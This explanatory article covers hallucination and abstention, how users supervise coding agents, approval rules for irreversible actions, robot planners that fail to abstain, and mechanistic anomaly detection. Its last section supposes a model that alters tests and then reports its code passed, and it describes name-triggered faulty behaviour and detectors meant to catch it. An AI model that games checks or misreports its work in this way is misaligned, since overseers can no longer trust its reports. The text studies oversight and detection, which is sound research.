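Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can avoid false output on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. These claims can both be true. A model that always abstained would state no falsehoods, but it would be useless, so the practical question is how many correct answers a model must give up for a given reduction in errors.

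*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the incentive argument and extends it. Developers also train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that pressure. The Tülu results are a partial counterexample, because preference training mostly improved abstention there.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in a test's instructions also has a limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The harm of an error depends on the situation, and users rarely state it. A model that abstains correctly when given an explicit penalty may not infer how harmful an error would be when a user asks about a dog's medicine.

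### When coding agents pause

The best data on agents in everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed use of its own programming agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026. By default, the user has to approve each action. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, an outside record of the product's controls, lists running commands and editing files among the actions that need permission, and notes that the user can stop the agent at any time.

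People relax these controls as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

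The interruption rate doesn't measure how often the agent should have stopped. Users interrupted most often (32%) to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. A user who has stopped watching won't interrupt. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. Supervising a turn that long is a vigilance task like the one Mackworth's volunteers did badly.

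On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it responds to difficulty. Anthropic cautions that it may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval before acting in 11%. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

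### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent should be more confident before emailing a customer than before editing a file, because the user can reverse the edit. Suppose asking the user a question takes 1 unit of their time and always gets the right answer. If a reversible mistake takes 10 units to fix, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 10%. If an irreversible mistake does as much harm as losing 1,000 units, the agent should ask when that chance is above 0.1%. No language model estimates its own errors that precisely, so requiring approval for every irreversible action is safer than using a confidence threshold.

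Such a rule works like the written limits on the landing camera. A program can detect a command that deletes files without determining whether the situation is unfamiliar, but it can't determine whether the user meant to delete those files.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of almost a million tool calls made through its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people very rarely. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, and nearly half of the sample was software work, where mistakes are often easy to reverse.

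Independent tests are less encouraging about agents' own judgement. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that plan for robots abstain when they should, using 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, in 9.2%. A Gemini model made specifically for robots abstained in only 16.5%. The three sizes of GPT 5.4 abstained at similar rates, and raising the GPT 5.4 models' reasoning effort made them abstain less.

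More reasoning therefore seems to make some models continue when they should stop, both when answering exam questions and when planning physical actions. One possible explanation for both is that their training rewarded completing tasks. Plain instructions can partly offset this tendency. *Knowing When to Quit* summarises a 2025 study in which Bonagiri and colleagues told agents to quit when uncertain, which made them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness.

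### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An agent can also give a confident, ordinary-looking output for the wrong reason. For example, a model that usually reports that its code passed the tests because the code works might one day give the same report because it altered the tests. Semantic entropy would be low and the text would look normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, aims to flag such an output because the internal processing that produced it was unusual, without anyone having to predict the unusual mechanism in advance.

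*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on models built to answer in two ways. If the prompt contained a name such as Alice, the model answered as well as it could. If it contained a name such as Bob, the model used a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes still gave the right answer. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and text sentiment.

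The detectors learned what normal processing looks like from easy questions with Alice-type names. They then had to pick out Bob-type cases among harder questions with names they had not seen. Many scored the activations with a familiar measure such as the Mahalanobis distance. Others measured how much altering parts of the network would change the answer.

The table gives AUROC in per cent for detectors that could also use unlabelled test examples. The quantum entropy score combines the distance from normal examples with the direction in which the new examples vary most unusually. The last two columns separate cases where the faulty rule gives the same answer as the normal method from cases where it gives a different one.

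| Model | Score | All cases | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy | 79.1 | 80.6 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy | 93.6 | 92.6 | 96.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Likelihood ratio | 82.8 | 84.6 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Gaussian mixture | 77.8 | 80.1 | 74.4 |

The detectors usually worked better when the faulty rule did not change the answer, and otherwise worked almost as well. That suits the aim of finding unusual processing, but many of these alarms would be false for an operator who wants to catch wrong answers.

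Results also varied greatly between tasks. Arithmetic was generally the easiest, while on Llama's other tasks the average AUROC was always below 80% and often close to chance. Switching detectors seldom helped, because tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the others. Detectors that learned only from normal examples, the only kind that could catch a new behaviour the first time it occurs, did modestly worse than those in the table.

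The experiment was also easier than the real problem, since the prompt contained a name that triggered the faulty rule. In an earlier version with one name of each type, most detection scores were higher, probably because the detectors were partly recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests.
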